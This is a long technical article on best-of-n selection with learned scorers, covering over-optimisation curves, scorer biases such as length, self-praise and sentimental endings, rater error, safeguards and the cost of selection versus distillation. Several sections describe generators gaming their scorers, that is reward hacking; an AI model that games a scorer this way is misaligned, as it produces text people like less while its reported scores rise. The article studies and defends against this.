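Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used human judgements to test for over-optimisation in summary writing. They trained several generators against an early version of their scorer, allowing each to move a different distance from the original model. Labellers then compared the generated summaries with ones written by people. Moderate training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even as their scores kept rising. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

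This is strong evidence that optimising too hard against a learned scorer can produce text that people like less. But the researchers used reinforcement learning, which can move a generator much further from its starting point than selection can. One of their trained models had a KL divergence of about 250. Best-of-2,048 has a KL divergence of 6.6, and reaching 250 would take about 10¹⁰⁹ drafts. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

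The same project's best-of-n comparison with ROUGE, described earlier, is more relevant to selection. The learned scorers remained much more reliable than ROUGE as the number of drafts grew, which is fairly reassuring, at least for texts of a sentence or two.

### Recent curves

Newer studies often use mathematics or reasoning questions because a program can check thousands of answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model answered such questions, and a scorer from the OpenAssistant project chose among up to 512 answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues used their own mathematics answers and a public collection in which 13 learned scorers rate answers to five kinds of task. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested best-of-64 on open-ended requests for help.

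| Study | Task | Scorer | Largest n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | School mathematics | OpenAssistant | 512 | Accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Harder mathematics | OpenAssistant | 512 | From 11.5% to 8.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Mixed reasoning | OpenAssistant | 512 | From 17.3% to 1.7% |
| Gui, Shao and colleagues | School and harder mathematics | Four scorers | 256 | No clear fall when the scorer saw question and answer |
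| Gui, Shao and colleagues | Programming | Eurus 7B | 32 | Peak at n = 2, then a fall of 5.9 points |
| Lin and Zhang | Open-ended requests | Skywork 8B | 64 | LLM judge's rating rose from 8.03 to 8.67 |

The fall to 1.7% is weak evidence of what would happen with written text. The scorer must have given its highest scores to a kind of response that was almost always wrong, and a response can be wrong for narrow reasons, such as one slip in a calculation, that have no clear equivalent in a notice or a story.

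Over-optimisation is also far from universal. In the public collection, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only 6 of 65 combinations of scorer and task, all of them in programming. In three of the six, selection made the answers worse at every *n* above 1, and by 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points at *n* = 32. One of those scorers had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

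How the user presents a text to the scorer can also matter. When Gui, Shao and colleagues gave one scorer the mathematics answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at 4 drafts and was 6 points lower at 256. Accuracy did not clearly fall when they hid the questions but kept the usual chat layout, so the unfamiliar layout may have caused much of the drop. The layout is therefore worth checking before blaming the scorer.

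Lin and Zhang's test is closer to ordinary writing, but it covers only n = 1 and n = 64. According to an LLM judge, selecting from 64 drafts still helped, but the test doesn't show whether selecting from fewer would have helped more. The trials on stories and edited paragraphs have the same limitation. For example, Fein and colleagues compared the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories, which can't show whether the highest-scoring of 16 would have been better.

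For creative writing, the closest thing to a full curve comes from training. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter generator on the verdicts of a scorer that wrote out its reasoning. As training progressed, they used a separate gold scorer to give the generator's stories chess-style ratings. The rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, slightly below the 542 that the same generator reached with an untrained judge. On the usual chess scale, stories from the peak would beat the later ones about 85% of the time. This suggests that over-optimisation can affect stories, but the gold scorer is itself a model that imitates Reddit votes, and the *n* at which selection would start to do harm can't be determined from these ratings.

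### What scorers overvalue

A preference for longer text is the best-documented example. Stiennon and colleagues' scorer undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports the same preference in creative writing, where a model trained on a conventional scorer produced responses about 50% longer than those of a model trained on example texts.

Gao and colleagues suggest that longer answers in a scorer's training data may be better because they contain more information, so the scorer might learn to give longer drafts higher scores. This works fairly well for ordinary drafts, but the longest of 1,000 drafts may be long for some other reason, such as repetition.

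A scorer's preference for length isn't always a mistake, but it becomes one when the scorer still raises scores for extra length that readers no longer prefer. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries, which covered more of the post. After the researchers adjusted for length, preference for their trained models' summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, but labellers still chose the larger model's summaries over the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

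**Self-praise and sentimental endings** also seem to earn undeservedly high scores. *Writing-Zero* found that scorers may favour texts that include justification or praise of their own writing. These additions were more than three times as long in the output of the model trained on the conventional scorer as in that of the model trained on examples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties that its method introduced during training on creative writing. One is for stories that continue for several paragraphs after their natural ending, repeat the theme and close with a poetic line. Another is for inventing a society as a metaphor for a single emotional lesson.

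These faults come from training, which can make a rare habit common, but they can affect selection too. A generator that adds a sentimental ending to one story in ten will produce at least one such ending in most pools of 16 drafts, and the scorer may choose a draft that has one.

**Surface fluency** is harder to separate from quality because clear, smooth sentences are part of good writing. The earlier evidence that LLM judges rate predictable text higher suggests that some scorers give fluency too much weight. Best-of-n would then favour the smoothest draft over one with a more useful detail.

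The evidence that scorers favor a **confident tone** or **flattery** is weaker. People who judge quickly may take confidence as a sign of knowledge, or prefer a text that compliments them, and a scorer trained on their choices would learn the same preferences. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that moderators may trust a model's notes too much because of their authoritative tone, but it didn't test this. The self-praise in *Writing-Zero* is different from flattering the reader. Both preferences are plausible, and a user could check for them by adding a compliment to some drafts, or removing the word "probably", and seeing whether the scores change.

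### When the raters are wrong

Everything so far concerns scorer error, in which the score differs from the raters' judgment. Rater error occurs when raters approve of a text that doesn't serve its purpose. Even a scorer that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce this error.

Wu and colleagues found signs of it among Community Notes about health on X. They used GPT-4.1 to check the sources of 634 notes that the crowd had rated helpful. About 89% of the notes had relevant sources, but only 75% also represented them correctly. In one case, a post claimed that Covid-19 vaccines had given 90% of vaccinated people an irreversible heart condition. The note linked to a page of general information about heart disease that didn't mention the vaccines.

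Two experts examined the 89 notes that had relevant sources but misrepresented them, and found claims the source didn't support, misreadings and overgeneralisations. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. That is reasonable, but the study doesn't measure the notes' fluency. Raters may not have opened the links, or may have already agreed with the conclusion.

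The finding can also be compatible with the study mentioned earlier, which found 97% of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, because a note can be true and still cite a page that doesn't support it. But such a citation is a serious fault for a reader who wants to check the claim.

The same problem has occurred with summaries. Stiennon and colleagues describe earlier research in which labellers thought a model's summaries were good but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. They responded by training labellers more closely and monitoring how often they agreed with the researchers. But disagreement doesn't always mean the raters are wrong. In one deliberately difficult comparison, where either choice is defensible, four of seven labellers chose a summary with an inaccurate statement over an accurate one that missed the point of the post.

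Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect rater error, because it defines the gold scorer's scores as correct. Training a learned scorer on more comparisons from the same raters wouldn't remove this error, because the scorer would only get better at predicting the raters' judgments, including their mistakes.

The two kinds of error need different tests. The building manager could look for scorer error by showing residents the winners from 4, 16 and 100 drafts and seeing whether their ratings stop rising. To look for rater error, the manager would have to check something other than the ratings, such as whether residents who had read the notice could say when the water would be off. A warm, well-written notice could pass the first test at every *n* and still leave residents unsure when they would have no water.

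## Which safeguards limit over-optimisation, and what do they give up?

Most safeguards against over-optimisation weaken selection, so they also miss some of the best drafts. A user can change the rule for choosing among scored drafts, the scores themselves, or the pool of drafts. Several of these methods have kept quality from falling as *n* grows, but nearly all the tests used mathematics or other questions with checkable answers. For writing, a modest *n* and regular checks by fresh readers are probably the best first safeguards.

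### Generating fewer drafts

Limiting *n* is the simplest safeguard. In the previous section's invented examples, stopping at 16 drafts instead of 100 lowered quality by 0.52 units when the scorer's errors were normally distributed, but avoided a loss of 0.41 units when one draft in 100 had a hugely inflated score. So a user who doesn't know which kind of error a scorer makes risks about as much by continuing as by stopping, and stopping takes less computation.

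A large *n* may add little anyway. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer a wide range of requests and used Prometheus, a much smaller judge model, to choose among the answers. Quality, as rated by GPT-4o, stopped improving at about 20 drafts. Most of their experiments used a sampling temperature of only 0.3, so quality might keep improving beyond that point if the drafts were more varied.

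### Choosing at random, with higher scores favoured

Soft best-of-n draws the winner at random and gives drafts with higher scores a better chance:

probability of draft i = e^(rᵢ/λ) / (e^(r₁/λ) + … + e^(rₙ/λ))

The setting λ (lambda) controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. When λ is near zero, the rule almost always returns the highest-scoring draft, as plain best-of-n does, but when λ is very large, every draft has about the same chance of being chosen.

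With λ at 0.5, the rule returns the four water notices with probabilities of 1%, 26%, 69% and 4%. The residents' average rating of the result would be 7.15, slightly better than the 7.0 for draft 3, because the rule sometimes returns draft 2, which they liked best. If the ratings of drafts 2 and 3 had been swapped, the residents would have liked the scorer's first choice best, and drawing at random would have lowered the average from 7.8 to 7.5.

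Plain best-of-n becomes more selective with every extra draft, but soft best-of-n with a fixed λ approaches a fixed distribution, in which each text's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/λ) and rescaled. Beyond a certain point, extra drafts therefore don't make its selection much stronger.

Khalaf and colleagues proposed a method called HedgeTune in 2025 to set the strength of selection from data. The building manager could apply the idea in three steps:

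1. Ask residents to rate every draft for a few dozen past notices.
2. For each of several values of λ, use the formula to calculate the average rating that soft best-of-n would have achieved.
3. Keep the value with the highest average.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested essentially this method on multiple-choice questions about images. They used an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could control, tuned the strength of selection on 200 questions and tested the result on 4,041 others. Without a scorer, the generator answered 63.4% correctly. As the scorer got worse, the tuned system's accuracy fell back towards that level. Once the scorer was right 40% of the time or less, roughly the rate for guessing, tuning switched selection off. Simply following the scorer would have been only as accurate as the scorer itself.

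The test didn't involve writing, but the principle should apply there too if the calibration ratings come from the right readers. The method's main drawback is that people have to rate many drafts that nobody will use.

### Pessimistic rules and the dispute over plain best-of-n

Soft best-of-n still gives enormous weight to an extreme score. With λ at 0.5, a draft that scores 10 points above another is about 485 million times as likely to be chosen. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a more pessimistic rule, under which a draft's chance of being chosen rises linearly with its score.

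The formulas in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) imply a selection rule in which a draft's chance of winning is proportional to 1 + r/λ, where r is its score from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.1, a draft that scores 1 is 1.8 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5. Under soft best-of-n with the same λ, it would be 148 times as likely.

When the scorer is good, that protection means giving up much of the benefit of choosing among drafts. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the draft this version returns scores about 0.64 on average, however many drafts there are, compared with 0.94 for plain best-of-16 and 0.50 for a random choice. Yu and colleagues also call Huang and colleagues' method too conservative in practice.

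Huang and colleagues also proved that plain best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable average quality, even when the scorer's average squared error is small. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (a co-author of the earlier paper) reply that in that paper's experiments, plain best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* mostly achieved better results than the pessimistic rule or needed fewer drafts.

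They mainly argue that win rate is often a better target than average quality, because people usually judge text, and train scorers, by comparing pairs. The choice of target matters when a few texts are extremely good or bad. Suppose one selection rule returns a notice rated 7.5 nine times out of ten, and one with the wrong day, rated 0, the tenth time. Another rule always returns a notice rated 7. The first rule wins 90% of comparisons, but its average rating is lower, at 6.75.

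For a birthday poem, win rate is probably the better measure, since a dull poem does little harm. A building manager should care more about the average, or about avoiding drafts that give the wrong day. Each paper is right about its own measure, so the dispute is mostly about what the user wants.

Sriraman and Block's proof that plain best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate also depends on choosing *n* well. In the proof, the most that its win rate can fall short of a better method's is the sum of two terms. The first term accounts for good texts that *n* drafts are too few to find, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The second grows roughly as *n* times the share of pairs that the scorer orders wrongly. For a scorer with 70% accuracy, that share is 0.3, so the second term already exceeds 1 with four drafts. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for a typical writing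 scorer. Plain best-of-n may still work well with such a scorer, as the trials with readers suggest.

They also propose a variant that stops selection from becoming stronger as *n* grows:

1. Choose a number M, such as 16.
2. Generate *n* drafts, such as 64, and score them.
3. Keep the top *n*/M drafts, here four, and return one of them at random.

If one draft in 100 has a hugely inflated score, plain best-of-64 returns such a draft 47% of the time. Choosing at random from the four highest-scoring drafts reduces this to 16%, but it also reduces the gain in quality. If the scorer's errors are normally distributed and the within-task correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the gain is about 0.95 standard deviations, compared with 1.17 for plain best-of-64.

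However, plain best-of-16 uses a quarter of the drafts, returns an inflated draft 15% of the time and gains 0.88. The variant is therefore most useful to someone who has already generated a large pool. Sriraman and Block report no experiments. Because M also needs tuning, they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a fall at large *n* isn't a concern.

### Adjusting caution to each prompt

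Hsu and colleagues argue that no fixed degree of caution suits every prompt. If only a few drafts score near the maximum, a pessimistic rule will rarely return them. If many do, strong selection gains less and is more likely to reward the scorer's errors. Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates which case applies:

1. Score the drafts and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √n, and the next one below them, r₍K₊₁₎.
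3. Average ln((1 − r₍K₊₁₎) / (1 − rᵢ)) over the top K. This average, κ, is larger when the scores crowd towards the maximum.
4. Calculate α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a setting that the user chooses.
5. Give each draft a weight of [1 + (α − 1) r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), and draw one in proportion to the weights.

This is soft best-of-n when α is close to 1 and the pessimistic rule when α is 2. If the top four of 16 scores are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, and the fifth is 0.80, then κ is about 0.88. With κ₀ at 0.1, α is about 1.9, so the choice is nearly as cautious as under the pessimistic rule.

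Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean many scores close to the maximum, whereas in the previous section the term meant a few extreme errors.

In tests with up to 1,024 drafts on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of plain and soft best-of-n tended to peak and then decline, while that of the pessimistic rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule without the decline. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended requests, but a model rated those answers, and the generator had only 1.4 billion parameters.

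The extra calculation takes almost no computing. Its main drawback for writing is that it needs many drafts. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimates are noisy with fewer than about 50, and many users will generate fewer than that. The estimate also uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish a group of good drafts from a group of overrated ones.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble combines the scores of several scorers, for example by averaging them, so that one scorer's mistake has less effect. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles help reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce it but don't eliminate it.

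The gain from averaging scorers depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each scorer's error has the same spread as the quality of the drafts, so that one scorer has a within-task correlation of 0.71 with quality. Averaging four scorers with independent errors raises the correlation to 0.89. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four scorers reach only 0.78, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.82. Averaging would not remove a preference for length that all the scorers learned from similar data.

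Wang and colleagues tested a more selective kind of pooling on school mathematics. Four small language models scored each answer by the probability they assigned to its wording, and the researchers tuned each model's weight on 200 questions with known answers. When Gemma 3, a small Google model, wrote the answers, single answers were correct 43.7% of the time. Pooling with equal weights raised this to 55.5% and tuned weights to 62.8%, while the best result for ordinary best-of-n was 59.4%. When the strongest of the four models wrote the answers, all three methods reached about 84%, compared with 81.5% for single answers.

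Pooling scorers is most attractive when they have different weaknesses and someone can measure which ones to trust. It multiplies the computation needed for scoring, which is usually acceptable for short texts.

### Capping the scores

Another approach is to cap scores at some limit. If the manager caps them at 1.0, drafts 2 and 3 of the water notice tie, and the system can choose between them at random. This resembles Sriraman and Block's variant, except the cut-off is a fixed score instead of a fixed share of the pool.

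The drawback of capping scores is that very good drafts look no better than good ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, measured the effect of capping in systems that use a scorer to steer a model token by token. In one system, the unmodified scorer raised the average response score from 2.95 to 3.10, but a capped version left it at 2.96. In another, capping raised the average slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29.

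An S-shaped curve, which separates scores most strongly around a threshold calculated for each prompt and flattens out at both ends, did better. It raised the two averages to 3.37 and 3.40. GPT-4 rated the results as equal to or better than those from the unmodified scorer about 67% of the time, but this figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the results were better.

These results don't transfer directly to best-of-n. An S-shaped curve, like any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order, doesn't change which draft plain best-of-n returns. Such reshaping matters only when the selection rule uses the size of the scores, as soft best-of-n does, or when several scorers are averaged. A hard cap does affect plain best-of-n, because it creates ties.

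### Penalising unfamiliar text

Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, lowers the scores of unfamiliar text, on which scorers are least reliable:

1. Generate ordinary responses to a set of prompts, without asking anyone to rate them.
2. Run the scorer on each response and record its internal representation, a list of numbers computed partway through.
3. Train a small second network to predict those numbers from the text.
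4. For each new draft, measure the squared error of the prediction and subtract a multiple of it from the score.

The second network predicts well for text like its training examples and badly for unusual text, so a large error suggests the draft is unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues trained it only on answers to school mathematics questions and tested it on three kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, with 512 drafts per question.

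| Questions | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three, but the last column shows that on the harder questions, ignoring the scorer and choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining the scorer with familiarity. When a scorer makes the result worse, replacing it is more important than adding a penalty.

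Part of the gain may also come from moving badly formatted answers down the ranking. In one example, the answer that the scorer ranked highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it down to 996th place, but a simple rule could have rejected it for the missing line.

Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring, which is manageable. For writing, the greater drawback is probably a loss of originality. An opening may be unfamiliar because it is garbled or because it is good, and the penalty applies in both cases. That is acceptable for a water notice, but a short story might lose its best drafts. Yu and colleagues did not test caution on writing, so a user who wants to try it on stories should first check whether readers' favourite drafts have high penalties.

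### Choosing the draft that agrees with the others

Minimum Bayes risk decoding favours the draft that agrees most with the rest of the pool. A judge scores each draft against every other draft, treating the other draft as a reference answer, and the system returns the draft with the highest average score. This can help because judges usually rate text more accurately when they have a reference answer, and because averaging reduces the effect of any single mistake.

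Wu and colleagues tested it with five Llama models, generating 30 drafts per request. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers an answer to GPT-4's, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench rates answers out of 10. GPT-4o judged both. The table shows the average change in score from each model's single answer at temperature zero.

| Draft chosen | AlpacaEval (points) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Longest | −3.5 | −0.04 |
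| Highest score from Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| Most words in common with the others | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| Highest agreement, judged by Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |

Of these safeguards, this one has the most encouraging result for writing. Its largest gains were in categories that mainly involve writing, including technical text, recommendations and creative writing. It also beat ordinary best-of-n with four other judge models.

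The comparison isn't quite even, because each draft received 29 judgements under the agreement method and one under best-of-n. But the extra judgements alone may not explain the difference, since averaging five ratings per answer improved a judge's choices only slightly in Landesberg's tests.

The number of comparisons rises roughly with the square of *n*. Sixteen drafts need 240 comparisons, and 30 drafts need 870 instead of 30 scores. Selecting by agreement also penalises a draft with a useful idea that the others lack. Draft 2 of the water notice is the only one that suggests filling a jug, and counting shared words would lower its score for that sentence. If most drafts repeat the same error, the method will tend to favour drafts that contain it.

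### Filters and refusing to choose

A hard filter removes drafts that fail a yes-or-no requirement before the scorer compares the rest, as Supernotes did with broken links. The manager could reject any notice that doesn't contain the day and both times. This is the best protection against errors that a program can detect reliably, because a high score can't restore a rejected draft.

Strict filters also shrink the pool. If only one draft in five passes, 16 drafts leave about three to choose from, and 3% of the time they leave none. Filters that rely on a learned model are less dependable. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) found that these filters let some bad text through and that selection can then favour it.

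Sometimes every draft is poor, and best-of-n still returns one. An ordinary scorer can't detect this, because it is trained only on which of two texts is better. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject both texts in a training comparison. With this option, a draft that scores 0 is as likely to be rejected as accepted, and one that scores 1.1 has a predicted 75% chance of acceptance.

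One system divides a budget of 32 drafts into two batches of 16. It stops after the first batch if the best draft's score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise generates the second. If no draft passes, it can decline to answer or hand the task to a person.

The threshold has to rise with the number of drafts, because the highest of many imperfect scores is more likely to be an overestimate. Rho and Lee calculate it from prompts that the generator handles badly. Suppose 90% of single drafts for such prompts score below zero. With 16 drafts, they set the threshold so that all 16 score below it 90% of the time, which requires each draft to have a 99.3% chance of doing so. In their experiment, the threshold was 0.60 for 16 drafts and 0.75 for 32.

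A very small generator had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier stood in for human readers. With 32 drafts, plain best-of-n produced 210 false acceptances, texts that the scorer rated above zero but the classifier didn't. The two-batch system produced 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

The system probably missed more good texts than that small fall suggests. The share of accepted texts that were acceptable rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. Combined with the counts of false acceptances, these percentages imply that the system accepted about a third fewer good texts. This estimate is rough, because the same figures imply more texts than the 1,000 prompts in the test.

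Rho and Lee also tried a threshold of zero, which returns the first acceptable draft and made generation more than 22% faster on average. Declining and calling a person may be well worth the missed texts for a customer service reply, but if a notice has to go out today, the manager would probably take the best draft and edit it.

### Checking with fresh readers

Nearly every safeguard here has a setting, whether *n*, λ, M or the size of a penalty. People who read the selected drafts have to choose it, because the scorer can't judge its own selections, and their judgements shouldn't have been used to train the scorer.

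The most informative test is still to have readers compare the scorer's top choice with a random draft from the same pool, with the two texts in random order. About 200 comparisons, each for a different task, give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. To find a good *n*, the manager can generate 64 drafts once per task, then take the scorer's top choice from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Readers can compare each of these with the same random draft, so testing three values of *n* requires no extra generation.

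Using the same panel to choose a setting and to report its success exaggerates the result. Suppose ten settings all have a true win rate of 60%, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 comparisons. Chance alone will make the best of them appear to win about 67% or 68% of the time. This is the same problem as choosing the highest of many noisy scores. Testing only the chosen setting on a second panel avoids the exaggeration.

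The panel's judgements can also improve the scorer. If residents keep preferring a randomly chosen notice to the scorer's heavily padded choice, retraining on those pairs can make the scorer rate padding lower. The retrained scorer will select different drafts, possibly with different faults, so it needs a new test with readers whose judgements weren't used to train it.

Some developers also retrain the generator on selected texts. Wu and colleagues did this in three rounds, using the drafts with the highest and lowest agreement for each prompt as examples of better and worse answers. A 13-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval result rose from 8.2% to 15.3% while it wrote only one draft per request, though GPT-4o was again the judge.

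Before adopting a retrained generator, a developer should have readers compare single drafts from it and the old one. Selection leaves the generator unchanged, so a user can undo a bad choice of scorer by removing it. After retraining, a fault that the scorer scored highly, such as a sentimental ending, may appear in most drafts.

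## When is selection better than training the generator on the same score?

Selection is usually better for someone who needs fewer than tens of thousands of texts, can't modify the generator, or hasn't yet tested the scorer's choices on readers. Training takes more compute at the start, but afterwards each text needs only one draft. Few studies compare the two on writing, and in most of them selection did at least as well as training on the same score.

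### From selected drafts to a trained generator

The simplest way to turn selection into training is to run best-of-n on many prompts and train the generator to imitate the winners, as Meta did for Llama 2. Distillation has the more ambitious goal of making the probability distribution of a single draft match that of the best-of-n winner. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the generator directly for a high score, without reference to *n*.

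One distillation method comes from Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. It uses *u*, the share of the original generator's drafts that score lower than a given draft:

1. For each training prompt, sample about 200 drafts from the original generator and score them.
2. Have the model in training write a new draft, score it, and find the share *u* of the 200 that it beats.
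3. Give the new draft a reward of (n − 1) × ln u.
4. Subtract ln(p/p₀), where p is the draft's probability under the model in training and p₀ its probability under the original.
5. Adjust the model by reinforcement learning to raise the average result.

With *n* = 16, a water notice that beats half of the original drafts gets a reward of −10.4, one that beats 90% gets −1.6, and one that beats 99% gets −0.15. Step 4 stops the model from writing the same top notice every time. The best possible trained model multiplies each text's original probability by uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of original drafts that the text beats, and then rescales, as best-of-n does.

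Only the ranking of scores matters, so a draft with a hugely inflated score gets no more credit than any other draft that beats all 200. But the inflated draft still counts as a top draft, so distillation reproduces the scorer's mistakes. Raising *n* takes no extra computation, because *n* is only a number in step 3.

### How close distillation comes

Amini and colleagues first trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They compared trained models on two goals, a high score and closeness to the original generator. Their method produced half of the results that no other trained model beat on both goals. Best-of-n did better than any trained model, and training a model simply to imitate the drafts it selected did poorly.

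In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* used *n* = 100 and a larger, separate scorer for evaluation. Best-of-n again came first, and the distilled model came closest to it. Distillation clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning at low temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones. For one post about a couple stuck in a routine, the summary from the original generator scored 3.08, compared with 4.59 from reinforcement learning, 6.79 from the distilled model and 9.18 from best-of-100.

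In that example, distillation achieved 61% of the gain from selection. Under the normal model used earlier, choosing from 10 drafts would give about 61% of the gain from choosing from 100. One post can't establish a general figure, and the selected summary was twice as long as the distilled one, which may have helped its score. Neither test had human readers.

Gui and colleagues train on both the best and the worst of *n* drafts. The model learns to write the best draft and to widen the gap in probability between the two by an amount that depends on *n*. With *n* = 8, their model had a high win rate on requests to an assistant, and its replies changed less in length than those of models trained with other methods. Amini and colleagues got worse results from this method, especially at high temperatures. Each team found its own method best, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

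Distillation can also run in rounds. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) applied a method of this kind to Google's Gemma models, using a reference model that changes during training. Repetition matters because one round can only make the generator as good as best-of-n from its starting point, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains.

Repetition also makes selection much stronger. If each of four drafts is already the best of four, the best of them is the best of 16, so ten perfect rounds would equal choosing from about a million drafts. With the invented scorer that rewards padding, the chosen notice became no better than a random one at a million drafts.

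### The break-even point

Selection costs extra for every text, while training costs a fixed amount. If *T* is the cost of training, *g* the cost of writing a draft and *s* the cost of scoring it, then:

break-even number of texts = T / ((n − 1) × g + n × s)

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts. Building the training data took 76 GPU-hours and $609 in fees for other companies' models. Each training run took 24 hours on eight GPUs and $53.50 in fees. At $2 per GPU-hour, the first trained model costs about $1,200 and each further run about $440.

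The listed price for Qwen-Plus, an Alibaba model, is $1.20 per million tokens written and $0.40 per million read. At those prices, a 600-word text costs about 0.1 cents to write and 0.03 cents to score.

| Drafts | Extra cost per text | Break-even, first training | Break-even, further run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 cents | 285,000 texts | 104,000 texts |
| 16 | 1.98 cents | 60,000 texts | 22,000 texts |
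| 64 | 8.22 cents | 15,000 texts | 5,300 texts |

The building manager, who sends a few notices a month, would never recover the cost of training. A service that writes a million texts a day would spend about $20,000 a day on best-of-16, so it would recover the cost of training within two hours.

These figures favour training in two ways. First, they include only one training run. If training took five runs to succeed, the break-even point at *n* = 16 would rise to about 150,000 texts. Second, they are based on one draft from the trained generator being as good as the selected one. If a model distilled from best-of-100 only matches best-of-10, it should be compared with generating 10 drafts per text instead of 100, which raises the break-even point from about 9,000 texts to 100,000.

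Distillation has its own upfront cost. Generating and scoring 200 drafts for each of 5,000 prompts, a million drafts in total, would cost about $1,300 at the same prices. Amini and colleagues found that 32 drafts per prompt gave competitive results on film reviews, and using that number would reduce the cost to about $200.

The cost of selection also depends on the generator. Drafts from a leading commercial model may cost ten times as much, which lowers the break-even point, but the developer may not let customers train the model on their own score. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that best-of-n needs only the generator's output, so it works with models whose parameters the user can't access.

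### Dropping weak drafts early

Much of selection's cost goes on finishing drafts that were never likely to win. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, reduce this waste in four steps:

1. Start far more drafts than the GPU's memory could hold if all of them ran to full length.
2. When the memory is nearly full, score the unfinished drafts.
3. Drop the lowest-scoring ones, for example the bottom half, and continue the rest.
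4. Repeat until the remaining drafts are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Stopping low-scoring drafts early works to the extent that a draft's early score predicts its final one. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 drafts and scored each after 256 tokens. The best possible cut-off at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the draft that scored highest in the end, but nobody knows that cut-off in advance.

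Best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the score that speculative rejection reached on one. A single GPU could hold 120 complete drafts at once, so the comparison is with pools of roughly 1,900 to 3,800 drafts. Someone who generates 16 drafts should expect a much smaller saving.

Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the results with those of best-of-120. The table gives win rates in percent.

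| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4 | 73.6 | 55.5 |

The last column matters most for writing because it is the only one for a finished assistant. The assistant's answers were shorter, so there were fewer chances to drop drafts. Using 32 times as many drafts as best-of-120 also won only 53% of comparisons, so for this model the method mostly saves work that would barely improve the results.

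Scoring unfinished drafts works badly for some kinds of writing. A joke's punchline comes last, and a story may open slowly for a good reason. Scorers are also usually trained on complete texts. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) points out that a dropped draft cannot be recovered. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) uses scorers designed to judge unfinished work, and reports 1.4 to 9 times less computing with no loss of accuracy. Its tests cover mathematics and other reasoning, where an early mistake often ruins everything after it, while a weak first paragraph is easier to recover from.

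### Reinforcement learning for writing

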